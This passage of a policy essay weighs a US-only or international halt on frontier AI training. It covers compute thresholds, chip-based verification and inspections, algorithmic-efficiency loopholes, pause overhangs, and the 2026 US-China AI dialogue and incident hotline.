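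The followers could also speed up, because researchers from the five companies would need new jobs. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, so a few hundred recruits could help a lab a lot. The researchers wouldn't have to go abroad, because they could join Microsoft, Amazon or the start-up Safe Superintelligence, which the nonprofits are not suing. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Safe Superintelligence is getting much more computing power through an investment by Nvidia. In the last row of the table, the halt gains less than three weeks.

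These estimates also depend on how fast the leaders would have moved. An 8-point gap that took four months to open implies a pace of 24 points a year, much faster than the long-run trend. At that pace American labs would reach the dangerous level in 7 months instead of 12, and a halt would gain another 5 months in every row. The estimates leave out unreleased models. scaling01 suspects that American labs are holding back their best ones, which would make the real gap larger.

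A seven-month delay is shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk, and it would use up America's whole lead. The new leaders might also be less careful. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in ten attempts it never refused to help build a hacking tool. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the House Homeland Security Committee says doing so costs a few thousand dollars. Chinese labs do take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

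Because a US-only halt would be so short, one option is to save it for the most dangerous moment. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once a lab has one, governments have to control how people use it as well as what labs train. That is a good argument for stopping early, but a US-only halt would still be short, and stopping for years would take an agreement that also covered China.

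### How governments could check a halt

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. Even DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, used about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 chips working for 90 days, if each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. Inspectors could look for that much electricity and heat. They could also count new chips as they leave the factory, because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from the Dutch company ASML.

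Under the draft treaty, governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. They would need physical access at first, because chips can't yet report their own use reliably.

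A hidden group of 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the rule makes it hard to train a frontier model in secret today. However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run at the 10²⁴ limit would match the ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

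For this reason the draft would also restrict research into better training methods. This restriction is the most troubling part of the draft and the hardest to check. Researchers can work on ideas without special equipment, so governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a bigger threat to freedom.

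Hidden sites are another weakness. Some chips are already in unknown places, and a government could build a secret data center. Controlling the chip supply will get harder as more countries learn to make chips. The Center for AI Safety cites a report by The Information that China has begun producing its own chipmaking machines on a large scale, though these are less advanced than ASML's best.

No treaty could recall models that people have already downloaded. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can adapt and rename an open-weight model and build it into other products, which makes it much harder to trace than equipment. Improving such a model also takes far less computing power than training a new one. Inspections could slow the development of more advanced models but would do little about dangerous ones already in circulation.

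### Fewer companies are easier to stop

A halt is easier to impose and check when only a few companies build frontier models, so a break-up that split a lab in two would make a halt harder. China's less concentrated industry illustrates the problem. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) says that the US has three leading labs and China has dozens of strong ones, so persuading one or two Chinese companies to stop would achieve little.

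Separating the companies' cloud computing businesses from their AI labs would not increase the number of labs. It might also help inspectors, because a cloud company without its own lab would have less reason to hide what its customers were training.

### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Opponents of a pause often warn of an overhang, in which chips accumulate while labs can't use them for large training runs, and progress jumps once the pause ends. If the computing power available for the largest run grew fourfold a year, a lab could use 16 times as much after a two-year pause. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the jump would be equivalent to using 144 times as much.

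Even then, AI would only catch up with where it would have been without the pause. The pause would still have delayed dangerous models, but people would have less time to find problems at each stage. Trailing labs could also catch up with the leaders during the pause, and in the race models, rivals take the most risks when they are close.

The overhang might be smaller than in this example, because companies buy chips to sell better models. Few would keep buying at the same rate during a pause with no end date. If they knew when the pause would end, they would have more reason to stock up. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers who expected a limit to expire could use the time to prepare for a surge.

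Finke's solution is to raise the limit gradually. If it doubled every six months, a 16-fold increase would take two years instead of happening all at once. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new international organization would set the conditions for raising the limit. Such conditions have few precedents, and none of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke examined set conditions for ending the whole agreement.

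Countries would also want a way out if a rival outside the treaty started to catch up. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. With a shorter notice period, a country could leave and gain a lead before the others had time to respond.

### What the US-China talks suggest

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. This promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks about AI safety, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would write a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). In September, when Trump hosted Xi in the US,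 the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Both governments can easily support these measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that criminals could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe anywhere, whether a lab built it in San Francisco or Shenzhen. A hotline lets each side warn the other without giving up any research.

A joint halt would require much more. American labs would have to give up the chance to extend their lead, and Chinese labs would have to stop while their models were still weaker. Each country would also have to let the other inspect its data centers. At the May summit, Xi and Trump avoided even the long-running dispute over chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. That confidence makes a halt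 harder to negotiate because the US has less to offer in return for China's cooperation.

Many American politicians are moving in the opposite direction. The House Homeland Security Committee sees China's open-weight models as an attempt to make other countries dependent on them, and wants the US to build an alternative.

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections when they feared a weapon enough. Finke notes that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and that countries later let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues concede that in 2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

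They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and the September hotline is a measure of that kind. Neither the hotline nor the May dialogue lets inspectors into data centers. An agreement to allow inspections of even one data center in each country would be much better evidence that a joint halt is possible.
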